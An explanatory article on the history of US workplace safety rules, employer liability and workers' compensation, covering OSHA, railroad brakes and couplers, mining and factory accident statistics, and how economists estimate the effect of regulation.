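# Workplace safety rules and medical licensing in US history, and whether deregulation makes technology safer

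## What safety rules are and how their effect is measured

Workplace safety rules and medical licensing are two of the main ways American governments have tried to protect people from dangerous work and bad doctors. For decades in the nineteenth century, factory owners could run machines without guards, and in many states anyone could treat the sick for money. States introduced factory laws and medical licensing piecemeal, and Congress did not pass the Occupational Safety and Health Act until 1970. The act created the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal agency that writes and enforces most workplace safety rules. Economists and campaigners still argue over how much these laws achieved, and people who want more rules for new technology and people who want fewer both cite this history.

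Safety trainers often say that the rules are "written in blood", meaning that they were adopted after people died. A common example is the March 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist factory in New York, which killed 146 workers because managers had locked the exits to stop them taking breaks. Fire and safety regulations followed, and Goodfellow Air Force Base's *History behind OSHA* traces the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 back to them.

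The usual reply is that accidents were falling before the rules came. In a 2022 Econlib post, the economist David Henderson showed a graph of American workplace deaths from 1933 to 1993 and asked readers to work out from the curve alone when OSHA began, to make the point that they would struggle to. Rules can be responses to deaths even if accidents were already falling, since a rule may follow one death and prevent few others, and a falling death rate may owe a good deal to rules older than the one in dispute.

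### Rules, licences, liability and information

A safety rule is a legal requirement that applies before any harm occurs. A machine-guard standard, for example, requires a cover over a saw's blade whether or not the saw has ever cut anyone. Safety rules cover many kinds of hazard. Those that OSHA proposed to loosen in July 2025 included rules on respirator fit-testing, chemical exposure and lighting (Sabitoni 2026, *OSHA’s Deregulatory Agenda Faces Pushback from Its Own Committee*). A year later, OSHA moved to roll back a rule on ladders (Boyle 2026, *After Industry Request, OSHA Moves to Roll Back Ladder Safety Regulation*). In November 2026 the separate agency for mines proposed changes to its 2024 rule on silica, a rock dust that scars the lungs. Barab (2026), a former OSHA official and a critic of the change, wrote in *MSHA Silica Proposal* that it would significantly weaken miners' protection.

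Licensing regulates people rather than machines. The law bars anyone without the state's permission from an activity, so an unlicensed healer commits a crime by treating a patient, even if they are more skilled than a licensed one.

Liability is the duty to pay for harm after it happens, enforced through lawsuits or compensation schemes. A driver who hits a pedestrian pays the hospital bill, and the prospect of that bill should make him drive more carefully. Workers' compensation is a variant in which employers pay fixed sums for work injuries regardless of fault, and workers give up most lawsuits in return.

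The mildest method is to provide information, for example through a warning label on a solvent or a training course. This leaves the decision to the worker, buyer or employer but tries to help them make a better one. In September 2026, OSHA was planning an alliance to provide employers and workers with shared safety information and training, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Pursues National Alliance to Prevent Severe Workplace Injuries* (2026).

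Liability takes two main forms. Under negligence, the party that caused the harm pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays even if it was careful. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant form and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

His model of how the two affect behaviour starts from an owner who can spend an amount *x* on care. The chance of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care minimises *x + p(x)h*. In an invented example, a saw accident does $100,000 of harm. With no guard, the yearly chance of an accident is 3%, so the expected harm is $3,000. A $1,000 guard cuts the chance to 1%, so the guard and the expected harm total $2,000. A $2,500 guard cuts it to 0.5%, for a total of $3,000.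 The $1,000 guard is the best choice. Under strict liability the owner pays for both the guard and any harm, so he buys the $1,000 guard. Under negligence he also buys it, provided the courts treat it as reasonable care, because having it frees him from paying for the harm.

Negligence and strict liability lead the owner to run different numbers of saws. Each extra saw costs society $2,000, but under negligence a careful owner pays only $1,000 of that, so he will run too many. Negligence also requires a court to work out what care was reasonable and what care the owner took, while under strict liability it needs to know only the harm. Both points assume that the victim sues and the owner can pay.

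### Why rules exist

Economists have two standard explanations for why states impose rules and licences in addition to liability. One is the information gap, in which the seller knows the quality of a service but the buyer cannot judge it. Arrow (1963), in *Uncertainty and the Welfare Economics of Medical Care*, traced the special economic problems of medicine to uncertainty about who will fall ill and whether a treatment works. A patient who recovers might have done so without treatment. An article in the magazine Proto (2013) contrasts doctors with cars. If one buyer's car is bad, the next buyer's is likely to be bad too, so word spreads and buyers avoid the brand. Doctors differ from one another, and patients rely on doctors to police their colleagues, which doctors are slow to do. A licence sets some minimum standard of quality.

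The other explanation is capture, in which the regulated trade uses a rule to keep out competitors. The classic source is Stigler's 1971 paper, *The theory of economic regulation*. He argued that industries generally acquire regulation for their own benefit, and that any occupation with enough political power will try to control who may enter it. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the paper.

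To test this, Stigler took the year in which each state first licensed each of eleven occupations, including barbers and physicians. He asked whether licensing came sooner for large trades, which have more votes, or for city-based trades, which can organise more easily. Physicians were licensed about 2.4 years earlier in states where the share of doctors living in big cities was ten percentage points higher. However, over half of the coefficients for the eleven trades were statistically insignificant, and Stigler conceded that the results were not robust.

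The result for physicians fits the information gap about as well. Newcomers to a city don't know, as villagers do, which local doctors lose their patients, so a licence is more useful to city people. An anniversary essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article. The economist Sam Peltzman holds a milder version of Stigler's argument, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He thinks a rule can be good for health and still favour large firms, because an established drug company can more easily afford to prove a drug safe than a small innovator can. A licence may therefore keep out quacks even if the trade lobbied for it out of self-interest.

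### Four claims that people run together

Writers who draw lessons from the years before the rules tend to mix four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The boldest claim, that the era before safety rules was safer in absolute terms, is false for industrial work. The CDC, the federal health agency, cites a count of about 23,000 industrial deaths in 1913 among 38 million workers, or 61 per 100,000. The rate for 2024 was 3.3 per 100,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024* (2026).

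A more careful claim is that work before OSHA was less safe but improving. *Will Deregulation Kill Workers?*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, gives a rate of 37 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1933 and 17 in the year OSHA was created. The article responds to Barab's warning that a smaller government would mean "limbs severed and lives lost". A fall of that size before 1971 shows that something other than OSHA was making work safer, but it doesn't show whether OSHA then added to the fall.

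The claim that rules slow the arrival of safer technology needs separate evidence about machines and treatments that came late or never came, which are hard to count. Rules could also bring safer technology sooner. According to ISHN's *Lack of regulations...can lead to loss of jobs*, David Michaels argued when he was head of OSHA that its regulations push companies to modernise. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) supplies a mechanism: courts make mistakes, unpredictable lawsuits scare firms away from new ventures, and a safety standard that reduces the penalties for firms that meet it can bring them back.

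The last claim is that liability can replace rules. Reason's article turns to it right after the falling death rate, citing the economist John Leeth's comparison of the $91.8 billion employers paid for workers' compensation insurance in 2014 with OSHA's $143.5 million in penalties. These totals don't show how much an employer saves by preventing one more injury, which is what gives him a financial reason to prevent it. If his premium hardly varies with his record, he saves very little. The early compensation schemes had this defect, according to the Department of Labor's *The Job Safety Law of 1970*, because premiums were so low that a good record earned only a slight discount. Leeth's estimate that the incentive from compensation premiums cuts workplace deaths by up to 22% is better evidence that liability helps, but it doesn't show that liability is enough. *A Model of the Socially Optimal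 Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell 1984) finds that either method can work better than the other, and that using both is generally best, because regulators know too little about the risks and injurers sometimes escape suit or cannot pay.

### Fatality rates and the mix of jobs

Most evidence on workplace safety is reported as a fatality rate, which is deaths divided by workers or by hours worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries* divides deaths by total hours and multiplies by 200 million, the hours that 100,000 people work in a year at 40 hours a week for 50 weeks. Before 2008 it divided by the number of people employed. The change raises the rate for part-time trades. If 400,000 shop assistants work half-time and ten die in a year, the rate is 2.5 per 100,000 by headcount and 5 by hours.

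Long-term comparisons of workplace death rates usually combine several different counts. The 1913 figure of 61 and the 1933 figure of 37 come from different reporting systems. For 1980, Reason gives 13 deaths per 100,000 workers, whereas *Deindustrialisation and the long term decline in fatal occupational injuries* (Loomis, Richardson and colleagues, 2004) gives 5.48, based on death certificates and excluding homicides, suicides and government workers. Reason compares its 13 with 3.4 for 2015, but the later figure comes from the Bureau's census, which has published data only since 1992, so part of that fall is due to a change in counting. The 95% fall between 1913 and 2015 in HumanProgress' *How the Free Market Made Work Safer* has the same problem. Work has certainly become much less deadly, but the exact rate of decline is unreliable.

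The overall workplace death rate can also fall without any job becoming safer. Suppose half of a country's workers are miners, with 100 deaths per 100,000 a year, and half are shopkeepers, with 2. The overall rate is 51. If miners fall to a tenth of the workforce and the risk in each job stays the same, the overall rate drops 77%, to 11.8 (10 from miners plus 1.8 from shopkeepers). To remove this effect, statisticians standardise the rate by applying the later death rates for each job to the earlier mix of jobs. Here the standardised rate is still 51, so safety has not improved.

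In practice, a fall in the death rate can reflect both a change in the mix of jobs and a fall in the risk within jobs. Loomis and colleagues studied 67,888 accidental deaths at work between 1980 and 1996, when manufacturing lost much of its share of jobs. The death rate fell by 45%, from 5.48 to 2.99. If the job mix had stayed as it was in 1980, the rate would have fallen by 38%, to 3.41. They put the contribution of the changing mix at 10–15%. As a share of the total fall (0.42 out of 2.49), it is about 17%, which is still a small part.

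The effect was even smaller for nonfatal injuries. Measure (2012) found in *Industry shifts in hours and nonfatal work injuries and illnesses, 2003–2008* that shifts between industries explained only 3–5% of the drop from 5.0 to 3.9 cases per 100 full-time workers. Death rates also fell within dangerous trades. The Economic Policy Institute, a labour-leaning think tank, reports that the rate in construction fell from 25 per 100,000 in the 1980s to about 11 in 2009.

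These studies answer the job-mix objection for recent decades but not for the years before 1980, which matter most to the "already falling" argument. They also hold only the mix of industries fixed, not the mix of jobs within each industry. If a mining company replaces coal-face miners with office clerks, mining looks safer even if work at the coal face is just as dangerous.

### The counterfactual

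The Economic Policy Institute credits the 1970 Act with an "essential role" in the improvement since, but a falling rate cannot establish that. Measuring the Act's effect requires an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the rule and so cannot be observed.

The crudest estimate of OSHA's effect extends the earlier trend. Reason's figures, 37 in 1933 and 17 at OSHA's creation, imply a fall of about 2% a year. Nine more years at that pace would have brought the rate to about 14 in 1980, and Reason gives 13. By this estimate, OSHA made little difference in its first decade. But the estimate assumes that the earlier trend would have continued on its own. One of Henderson's readers objected that computing power per dollar has also followed a fairly straight line for decades, yet nobody concludes that the transistor and the microchip did nothing. A trend may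 need a new cause every few years to continue. Some states also had safety regulations before 1971, so the earlier trend doesn't show what would have happened without rules.

A better method compares places that adopted a rule at different times. Workers' compensation laws are one example: nine states followed the first within a year, and most of the others had done so by 1921. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one state adopts the law in 1912 and its death rate falls from 60 per 100,000 in 1911 to 45 in 1916. A neighbour that waits until 1920 goes from 50 to 42 over the same years. The first state's rate fell by 15 and the neighbour's fell by 8 without the law, so the estimated effect of the law is 7 fewer deaths per 100,000. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Lasting differences between the states, such as one having more mines, cancel out because the method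 compares only changes.

The method works only if the two states would have moved in parallel without the law. The neighbour's figure fell by 16%, and the same percentage fall from 60 would leave the first state at about 50, which reduces the estimated effect of the law from 7 to about 5. A state may also pass a law because its employers and unions are already taking safety more seriously, and the results of their efforts are then mistaken for an effect of the law. As the saying about blood suggests, a state may legislate after a terrible fire or mine explosion. Its "before" year is then unusually bad, and deaths would have dropped the year after anyway. New laws can also change the counting, since workers who can claim compensation have a reason to report injuries that they previously did not.

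Researchers can at least compare states that adopted medical licensing or workers' compensation early with states that adopted them late. Congress applied the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 to the whole country at once, so studies of OSHA have mostly had to compare workplaces that its inspectors visited with workplaces that they did not.

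## Dangerous work before 1910

Nobody knows how many Americans died at work in 1850. In his 2001 short history of American workplace safety, Mark Aldrich found only fragmentary records from before the 1880s, which he blames on a lack of interest at the time. Before industrialisation, labourers risked injury from animals, hand tools, ladders and stairs. Factories brought steam engines, power-driven machines and elevators. Aldrich thinks it is unclear whether the new technology made work more dangerous overall, so the claim that farming was safer than factory work may be true but can't be proven.

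Mining deaths contradict the claim that industrial work was safer before regulation even more clearly than the national figures do. In 1900, when mines still had weak rules, about 300 of every 100,000 American miners died at work. A century later, the number was about nine. The early counts are rough, but they would have to be about thirty times too high for the claim to be true, and it is more likely that some deaths went unrecorded.

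### What an injured worker could recover

With so few safety rules, a worker's main protection was the law of negligence. Employers owed their workers reasonable care. *Compensation for Accidents before Workers' Compensation* (Fishback and Kantor, 2000) divides this into providing enough competent coworkers, proper rules, a safe workplace, safe equipment and warnings about danger. An injured worker had to prove that the employer had failed in one of these duties and that the failure had caused the injury. If he succeeded, he was entitled to compensation for lost wages, medical costs, and pain and suffering.

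Proof was hard to get because the witnesses were usually coworkers who feared for their own jobs, and a final decision could take four years. Courts also relied heavily on custom to define reasonable care. In *Warner v. Erie Railroad* (1868), New York's highest court required employers to inspect equipment only as often as custom prescribed. Ranney (2021) points out in *The Burdens of All* that employers themselves set the custom.

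A worker who proved negligence could still lose if the employer established any one of three defences. One was the fellow-servant rule, under which an employer was not liable when one of his workers injured another. This was an exception to the older principle that a master answers for the harm his servants do. In the leading American case, *Farwell v. Boston & Worcester Railroad* (1842), a switchman's mistake had derailed a train and injured its engineer, Nicholas Farwell. A passenger hurt in the derailment could have sued the railroad, but Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw of Massachusetts held that Farwell had accepted the ordinary risks of the job in return for higher pay. Shaw also thought that workers could spot a careless colleague as well as their employer could, and could quit if he did nothing. He admitted that an engineer can't watch men in other departments, but he saw no practical way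 to separate one department from another and allowed no exceptions.

The doctrine of assumption of risk barred workers' claims over the normal dangers of their trade, such as a steeplejack's fall from a steeple, and over unusual dangers they knew about. Most courts made an exception when a worker reported a defect and the employer promised to repair it. The worker could then carry on for a reasonable time without being treated as having accepted the danger.

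The third defence, contributory negligence, prevented any worker whose carelessness had helped cause the accident from recovering damages. The *Compendium on Workmen's Compensation* (National Commission on State Workmen's Compensation Laws, 1973) gives the extreme case of a worker who was 1% to blame and recovered nothing from an employer who was 99% to blame. By 1907, 26 states had passed laws that limited the defences, but many of these laws covered only railroads, and no state had removed all three defences for every employer.

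Some legal scholars have defended the system as efficient. Richard Posner and William Landes argued that negligence law made employers prevent any accident that was cheaper to prevent than to suffer, and that the defences gave workers a reason to be careful and to report dangerous colleagues. Higher wages would compensate workers for the remaining risk, and they could use the extra pay to buy insurance. Shaw's assumption about pay had some basis, since some railroads paid more for dangerous jobs. But the argument holds only if injured workers with good claims collected on them, and few seem to have done so.

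Fishback and Kantor drew on state investigations and other surveys of fatal accidents, mostly from 1906 to 1918. About 43% of the families of workers killed received nothing from the employer. Including those families, the average payment was 56% of one year's pay, while the lost wages were worth ten to twenty years' pay, so employers paid roughly 3–6% of the loss. In a Pennsylvania sample from 1914, two-thirds of the families had expenses from the accident that were higher than the employer's payment.

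Many of the families who received nothing may have been owed nothing under the law, since surveys of the time found the employer at fault in anywhere from 0.2% to 48% of accidents. The small payments to other families are harder to justify, because a family with a valid claim should have received many years' wages. In three of the four samples with detailed figures, fewer than 1% of families got more than four years' pay.

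The National Commission cites an estimate that no more than 15% of injured workers recovered damages. Fishback and Kantor found that about 60% of workers with nonfatal injuries received something, but most of those payments were informal. Of 994 New York workers with temporary injuries, only 110 were paid through a legal claim or suit. The 60% figure is also too high, because it is based largely on accidents that employers chose to report.

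Payments this low gave employers little reason to prevent accidents. The $1,000 guard in the earlier saw example prevents $2,000 of expected harm a year. An owner who expects to pay for only 5% of that harm saves $100 a year by fitting the guard, so he won't buy it.

### American and British death rates

Aldrich's comparison with Britain shows that American mines and railroads were dangerous even by the standards of the time. The rates below are his, converted to deaths per 100,000 workers a year. Trainmen were the crew members who coupled cars and worked the brakes.

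| Workers and years | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Coal miners, 1890–94 | 252 (bituminous), 329 (anthracite) | 161 |
| Coal miners, 1900–04 | 353 (bituminous), 313 (anthracite) | 128 |
| All railroad workers, 1889 | 267 | 114 |
| All railroad workers, 1895 | 231 | 95 |
| All railroad workers, 1901 | 250 | 89 |
| Trainmen, 1889 | 852 | 426 |
| Trainmen, 1895 | 645 | 322 |
| Trainmen, 1901 | 735 | 221 |

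Much of the gap between American and British death rates in coal mining came from geology and prices. British seams were deep and the coal was expensive, so companies took out nearly all of it and held up the roof with waste rock. The men worked close together, which made them easy to supervise, and they needed little blasting. American coal was plentiful and near the surface, so companies left pillars of it to support the roof and added timber. Miners worked in separate rooms, where nobody could watch them and they did a lot of blasting. Most were paid by the ton, so they lost money when they spent time on safety. American methods produced more coal per worker, so the gap with Britain would be narrower in deaths per ton, but deaths per worker matter more to a man deciding whether to go down the mine.

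Because distances were long and the population was sparse, railroads carried mostly freight. Freight trains were more dangerous for their crews, who had to step between moving cars to couple them and ride on top to work the brakes. High wages and light traffic led companies to build cheaply and use few signals, so trains derailed and collided more often.

Aldrich adds a legal cause, that accidents cost American employers so little. But differences in liability can't explain much of the gap with Britain in the early 1890s, because British workers had no better chance in court. The National Commission found that British judges gave employers' defences even more weight, and that a reforming act of 1880 failed in practice. Britain did not introduce workers' compensation until 1897, and then only for certain industries. Rules might explain some of the gap, since Britain had had factory inspectors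 since 1833, but geology and traffic were so different in the two countries that these figures can't show how much.

American work was not getting steadily safer in this period. The death rate in bituminous mines rose 40% in a decade, while the British rate fell by a fifth. The death rate for American railroad workers was only slightly lower in 1901 than in 1889. Anyone arguing that safety was improving before the rules would need evidence from a later period or another industry.

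### State inspectors

States regulated these industries to some extent. They set up railroad commissions from the 1840s, Pennsylvania created the first state mining commission in 1869, and Massachusetts passed the first factory safety act in 1877. By 1897 fourteen states had factory acts, according to a history by the U.S. Department of Labor, and ten of them let inspectors order guards on machinery.

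Most of these bodies had too few staff or too little power to change much. Massachusetts first gave the job to its state detectives, who enforced the law poorly, and did not appoint proper factory inspectors until 1879. Connecticut still had only one inspector in 1897, ten years after it began inspections. Ohio set fines but at first made no provision for prosecutors to collect them. In Wisconsin, an employer could end the matter by promising to fix the problem. New York's inspectors complained in 1887 that they had to "pass silently by" dangerous machines because the law gave them no authority over saws, belts or gears. Missouri left factory inspection to its larger towns, but few carried it out, and the state's labour commissioner called the law a "dead letter" in 1899.

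In the 1880s, Connecticut's labour commissioner opposed factory inspection because he thought that employers' own inspections worked better and that compulsion would make employers resentful. Factory rules before 1910 were too weak to test his view, and the only serious test of a safety rule in that period came on the railroads.

### Brakes and couplers

On most freight trains, a worker joined two cars by walking or jogging between them, guiding an iron link into place and dropping a pin through it. Workers often had their fingers crushed or were run over. *A Dangerous Ride* (Hutchinson, 2012) describes the death of John Restorf, who in October 1877 caught his foot on a railroad tie while uncoupling two moving cars and lost both lower legs. To stop the train, other men climbed along the roofs of the cars and set the brakes by hand.

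Safer railroad equipment already existed. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869 that let the engineer stop the whole train from the locomotive. Eli Janney patented a coupler in 1873 that locked when two cars met and that a worker could release from the side of the car. By 1889, about 95% of passenger cars had both, but under 8% of freight cars had air brakes and about 6% had automatic couplers.

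Usselman (1984), in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains*, traces the delay in adopting new brakes and couplers largely to railroads' exchange of freight cars. A company's newly equipped cars would leave for other lines and run alongside cars without the equipment. Brakes and couplers were of little use until most companies had compatible ones, and inventors were offering many kinds. Early air brakes also jolted long freight trains badly. The railroads' trade association, the Master Car Builders, ran trials in 1886 and 1887, after which Westinghouse produced a faster brake and the association adopted a standard shape for couplers. Some western companies moved earlier because common ownership made it easier to coordinate. By 1891 at least three-quarters of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes, according to notes published by Stanford University.

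In 1889 the Interstate Commerce Commission, the new federal railroad regulator, published its first national accident statistics. Coupling cars had killed about 300 railroad workers and injured 6,800. These were 15% of all deaths and a third of all injuries among railroad employees. In March 1893 Congress passed *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*, usually known as the Safety Appliance Act. From January 1898 every car in interstate traffic had to have automatic couplers, and every train had to have enough cars with power brakes for the engineer to control its speed. The fine was $100 per violation. Because railroads exchanged cars, the act also let a railroad that had fitted enough brakes refuse cars without them from other lines.

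The act also changed liability, so that a worker hurt by unlawful equipment no longer assumed the risk, even if he had known about the equipment and stayed in the job. Quimbee's *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Co*, a case summary, describes a brakeman who lost a hand trying to join an engine to a dining car with a different coupler. The trial court ruled that he had assumed the risk. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Johnson v. Southern Pacific Company* (1904), rejected a narrow reading of the act and held that it required automatic couplers on engines too.

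Companies said they lacked the money during the depression of the 1890s, and the commission extended the deadline to August 1900. By mid-1901 about 98% of freight cars had automatic couplers. Some of them would have had the couplers even without the act. *Use Of Air Or Train Brakes*, by Webb, puts the share of all equipment with automatic couplers at under 8% in 1889. The share was about 25% when the act passed, and at the same pace it would have reached about 60% by 1901. This estimate is crude, since adoption might have sped up once the industry had a standard, and several states had already passed their own railroad safety laws.

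The difference between the act's two main requirements is better evidence that it mattered. The act required couplers on every car but brakes only on "a sufficient number". By 1903, according to figures in *Railway Equipment*, 98.5% of cars and locomotives had automatic couplers and 81% had train brakes. Congress and the commission then raised the required share of braked cars in stages, and by 1910 nearly 99% of freight cars had brakes.

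McDonald (1993), in *The Federal Railroad Safety Program*, gives yearly counts of coupling accidents, which work out at the following rates per 100,000 trainmen.

| Year | Killed in coupling | Injured in coupling |
|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 173 | 4,873 |
| 1894 | 113 | 3,461 |
| 1899 | 101 | 2,826 |
| 1901 | 78 | 1,137 |
| 1904 | 106 | 1,381 |
| 1908 | 70 | 1,106 |

McDonald credits the act with a rapid and dramatic fall from 1893, but deaths dropped most steeply within a year of its passage, long before the deadline, as the depression cut traffic. The injury rate is more persuasive evidence for the act, because it fell 60% between 1899 and 1901, just as the last companies had to comply, and stayed down when traffic boomed.

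Between 1895 and 1901, trainmen became safer only from the dangers that the new equipment addressed. By Aldrich's figures, their death rate from coupling fell from 120 to 78 per 100,000, almost the British level, and the rate from falling off cars or hitting overhead obstructions fell from 244 to 203. The rate from all other causes, such as collisions, rose from 281 to 454. The brakes may have contributed to these other deaths, since they allowed heavier and faster trains.

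Coupling deaths had risen by 1904 partly because of poor maintenance. The commission reported that year that a fifth of the country's cars had defective couplers. In 1908 the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could not escape liability under the act by showing that it had taken reasonable care of its equipment, and by 1910 only about 1% of cars had defective couplers.

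## Employer liability and the fall in accidents, 1908–1940

In 1908 Congress passed a liability law that sharply limited the defences a railroad could raise when a worker in interstate commerce sued it. Aldrich estimates that a death that had cost a railroad perhaps $200 now cost it $2,000. Over the next dozen years most states went further and introduced workers' compensation. Accident rates in large factories fell for most of the next three decades. This is the best American evidence that liability protects workers better than detailed rules do, but several other things changed in the same years.

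### Why employers, unions and insurers agreed

By 1910 employers could no longer count on winning in court. Seven states limited employers' defences outside the railroads in 1900, and 23 did so by 1911 (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *The Timing of Workers' Compensation's Enactment in the United States*). State supreme courts heard about three times as many workplace accident cases in 1911 as in 1900. Employers feared large jury awards and bought insurance against them, but only 25–40% of the premiums they paid reached injured workers (Fishback and Kantor 2000, *Framing the Issues*). The rest went to lawyers, administration and profit.

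Unions had long opposed workers' compensation because, according to the Department of Labor's *Progressive Ideas*, they did not want their members to lose the right to sue, which occasionally brought a very large award. John Mitchell, president of the mine workers' union, also doubted that employers would remove hazards just to get cheaper insurance. Around 1909 Samuel Gompers, head of the American Federation of Labor, switched the federation's position to support. In 1910 the investigator Crystal Eastman published *Work-Accidents and the Law*, a survey of a year's accidents around Pittsburgh, which argued that employers would prevent accidents once they had to bear the cost. Insurers expected new business, and their compensation premiums rose from nothing in 1911 to $114 million in 1920, while their liability premiums fell by an estimated $41.5 million.

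Only legislation could make this bargain binding. Some employers tried to make it privately, but courts refused to enforce contracts signed before an accident that waived the worker's right to sue, and 28 states had put the same rule into law.

New York passed a compulsory compensation law for especially dangerous jobs in 1910, but the state's highest court struck it down in *Ives v. South Buffalo Railway* (1911). The state then amended its constitution and passed another compulsory law in 1913. Most other states avoided the constitutional problem by letting employers choose between compensation and negligence suits. The terms favoured compensation, because employers who chose negligence suits lost all three of the old defences. Between 1911 and 1921, 43 states adopted compensation. Mississippi was the last to do so, in 1948, according to Fishback.

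### What a death cost the employer

New Jersey's 1911 workers' compensation law was the model for many others. Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, give the example of a man with a wife and two children who earned the national average of $14.83 a week. If he died at work, his employer owed the family 45% of his wage, or $6.67 a week, for 300 weeks, plus $100 for the funeral. At 5% interest, those payments were worth $1,840 when they began, about two and a half years' pay.

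Before the law, the same family would have received roughly $370, based on the average payment of about half a year's pay. The payment for a death therefore rose about fivefold. The first laws in other states set different amounts, worth more than five years' pay in Washington, New York and Oregon and about two in Georgia, Vermont and Virginia.

Most of the increase came from deaths for which employers had previously paid little or nothing. A family with a strong claim might gain hardly anything. In 1916 a slab of slate killed Jim Hurd, a Virginia coal miner, in a passage where the company was responsible for the roof. The company's lawyers expected to lose in court. Hurd's brother demanded $8,000, and the company settled for $2,500. Under the state's 1919 compensation law, the family would have received at most $3,100, spread over nearly six years. The old system "worked like a lottery",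 according to Social History Portal's *Origins of Workers' Compensation*, a review of Fishback and Kantor's book. Under compensation, almost every family got something, and in Ohio in 1915 only 2.9% of bereaved families received nothing.

New Jersey's employers now covered about 12–25% of a dead worker's lost wages, up from only 3–6%, but most of the loss still fell on others. The owner in the earlier saw example would now save $250–$500 a year, rather than $100, by fitting the $1,000 guard. He still wouldn't buy it, but he might buy a cheaper one.

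Employers also recovered part of the cost through lower wages. In coal mining, hourly earnings fell by about 1.7 cents for each extra cent of expected benefits, which was enough to cover the employer's insurance as well. Wages fell somewhat less in lumber and hardly changed in the unionised building trades.

The economist James Chelius pointed out in *The Control of Industrial Accidents* that if workers know the risks and can bargain freely, dangerous jobs already pay more, and an employer who makes the work safer can pay less. Changing who is liable then changes only how the employer pays for danger. The fall in miners' wages suggests that this was partly true, and that the real cost of an accident to employers rose less than fivefold. It probably still rose, because an insurance inspector could see a new machine guard and adjust the premium, whereas a man looking for work would seldom know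 about it.

### Safety departments and machine guards

Large firms responded by hiring engineers whose whole job was to prevent injuries. The engineers put covers over gears and belts, and fitted locks that stopped a machine from starting unless its guard was in place. They redesigned power levers so that an accidental knock turned the machine off. Ford's engineers sent their improved designs to the toolmakers, and in time manufacturers sold machines with guards as standard. This helped small firms too, since they bought the same machines. Jason Crawford's *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, published by The Roots of Progress, gives the fullest short account of these changes.

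Firms also changed their training. One steel company found that men with less than 30 days' experience had accidents at twelve times the company average. Firms taught newcomers where to stand and how to lift, and ran contests between teams for the lowest injury rate. In 1913 companies founded the National Safety Council to share what they learned, and "Safety First" became the safety movement's slogan.

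Many workers disliked the safety measures. Older men resented being taught jobs they had done for years, and thought that "someone had to get hurt, occasionally". Only eleven of the more than 50,000 strikes in the building and coal trades in the 1880s and 1890s were directly about safety. At least six coal strikes were against safety measures, five of them against a new lamp.

The injury rates below, per million hours worked, are from Aldrich, some of them as Crawford reproduces them.

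| Industry or firm | Years | First rate | Last rate | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 1907–39 | 80.8 | 9.7 | 88% |
| Portland cement | 1909–39 | 97.0 | 4.3 | 96% |
| DuPont (chemicals) | 1912–37 | 43.2 | 1.9 | 96% |
| Paper and pulp | 1920–39 | 46.3 | 15.2 | 67% |
| All manufacturing | 1926–39 | 24.2 | 14.9 | 38% |
| Coal mining | 1931–39 | 89.9 | 69.5 | 23% |

The death rate in steel also fell, from 0.40 per million hours worked in 1910–13 to 0.13 in 1937–39. In the units used today, that is equivalent to 80 and 26 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers.

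The fall in steel injuries does not match the timing of the compensation laws very well. The industry's injury rate had already fallen from 80.8 in 1907 to an average of 44.1 in 1910–13, about half of the whole fall to 1939. Pennsylvania, the centre of the industry, did not pass a compensation law until 1915. U.S. Steel had voluntarily started a safety programme and its own compensation scheme before then, so it was not responding to costs the law imposed. Its accident rate fell 43% within a few years, according to the Department of Labor. Part of the industry's early drop may reflect an unusually high starting point, since 1907 was a boom year for most of its length and accidents rise in booms. Part may also be due to the threat of legislation, or to journalists' reports of deaths in the mills.

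Other changes also made factories safer. Workers changed jobs less often, so fewer of them were new to their machines. Electric motors replaced the overhead shafts and belts that used to catch hands and hair, and electric light made hazards easier to see. Aldrich tried to separate the effects of safety work from those of lower turnover and shorter hours. He estimated that safety technology and practices cut injury rates by 3.7% a year from 1926 to 1945, or about half in total. The actual rate in manufacturing was only 23% lower in 1945 than in 1926, because the wartime boom had pushed it back up. His estimate implies that injuries would have been much higher without the safety work, but it does not show how much of that work firms did because of workers' compensation.

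### Fewer machinery deaths, more mine deaths

Comparing states that adopted workers' compensation at different times gives a more direct test. Fishback and Kantor summarise several such studies, with opposite results in different industries.

In 1976 Chelius used death certificates from 26 states to study deaths from machinery other than motor vehicles between 1900 and 1940. About 87% of these deaths happened in workplaces. He found that machinery deaths per worker fell after states passed compensation laws and after they passed laws limiting employers' defences, allowing for whether a state had safety regulations. David Buffum reanalysed the data in 1992 and got the same result with Chelius's method, but when he changed the method, the effect shrank and was no longer statistically significant. Chelius's rate could also reflect changes in the share of workers who used machines, because he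 divided by the whole labour force. Buffum found clearer evidence on the railroads, where accidents fell after the federal liability law.

Fishback studied coal mining in 23 states from 1903 to 1930, controlling for state mining rules, coal prices, cutting machines, working days and strikes. Death rates were 28% higher under state compensation laws and 20% higher under state laws limiting employers' legal defences. The 20% increase meant one more death a year for every 965 men who worked an average year. Buffum built his own sample and found increases of 19% and 25%.

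Fishback and Kantor attribute the difference to who could prevent accidents most cheaply. In a factory, that was usually the employer. A guard over a gear protected workers all day without supervision, and a foreman could see sixty men in two hours or watch the whole floor from a catwalk.

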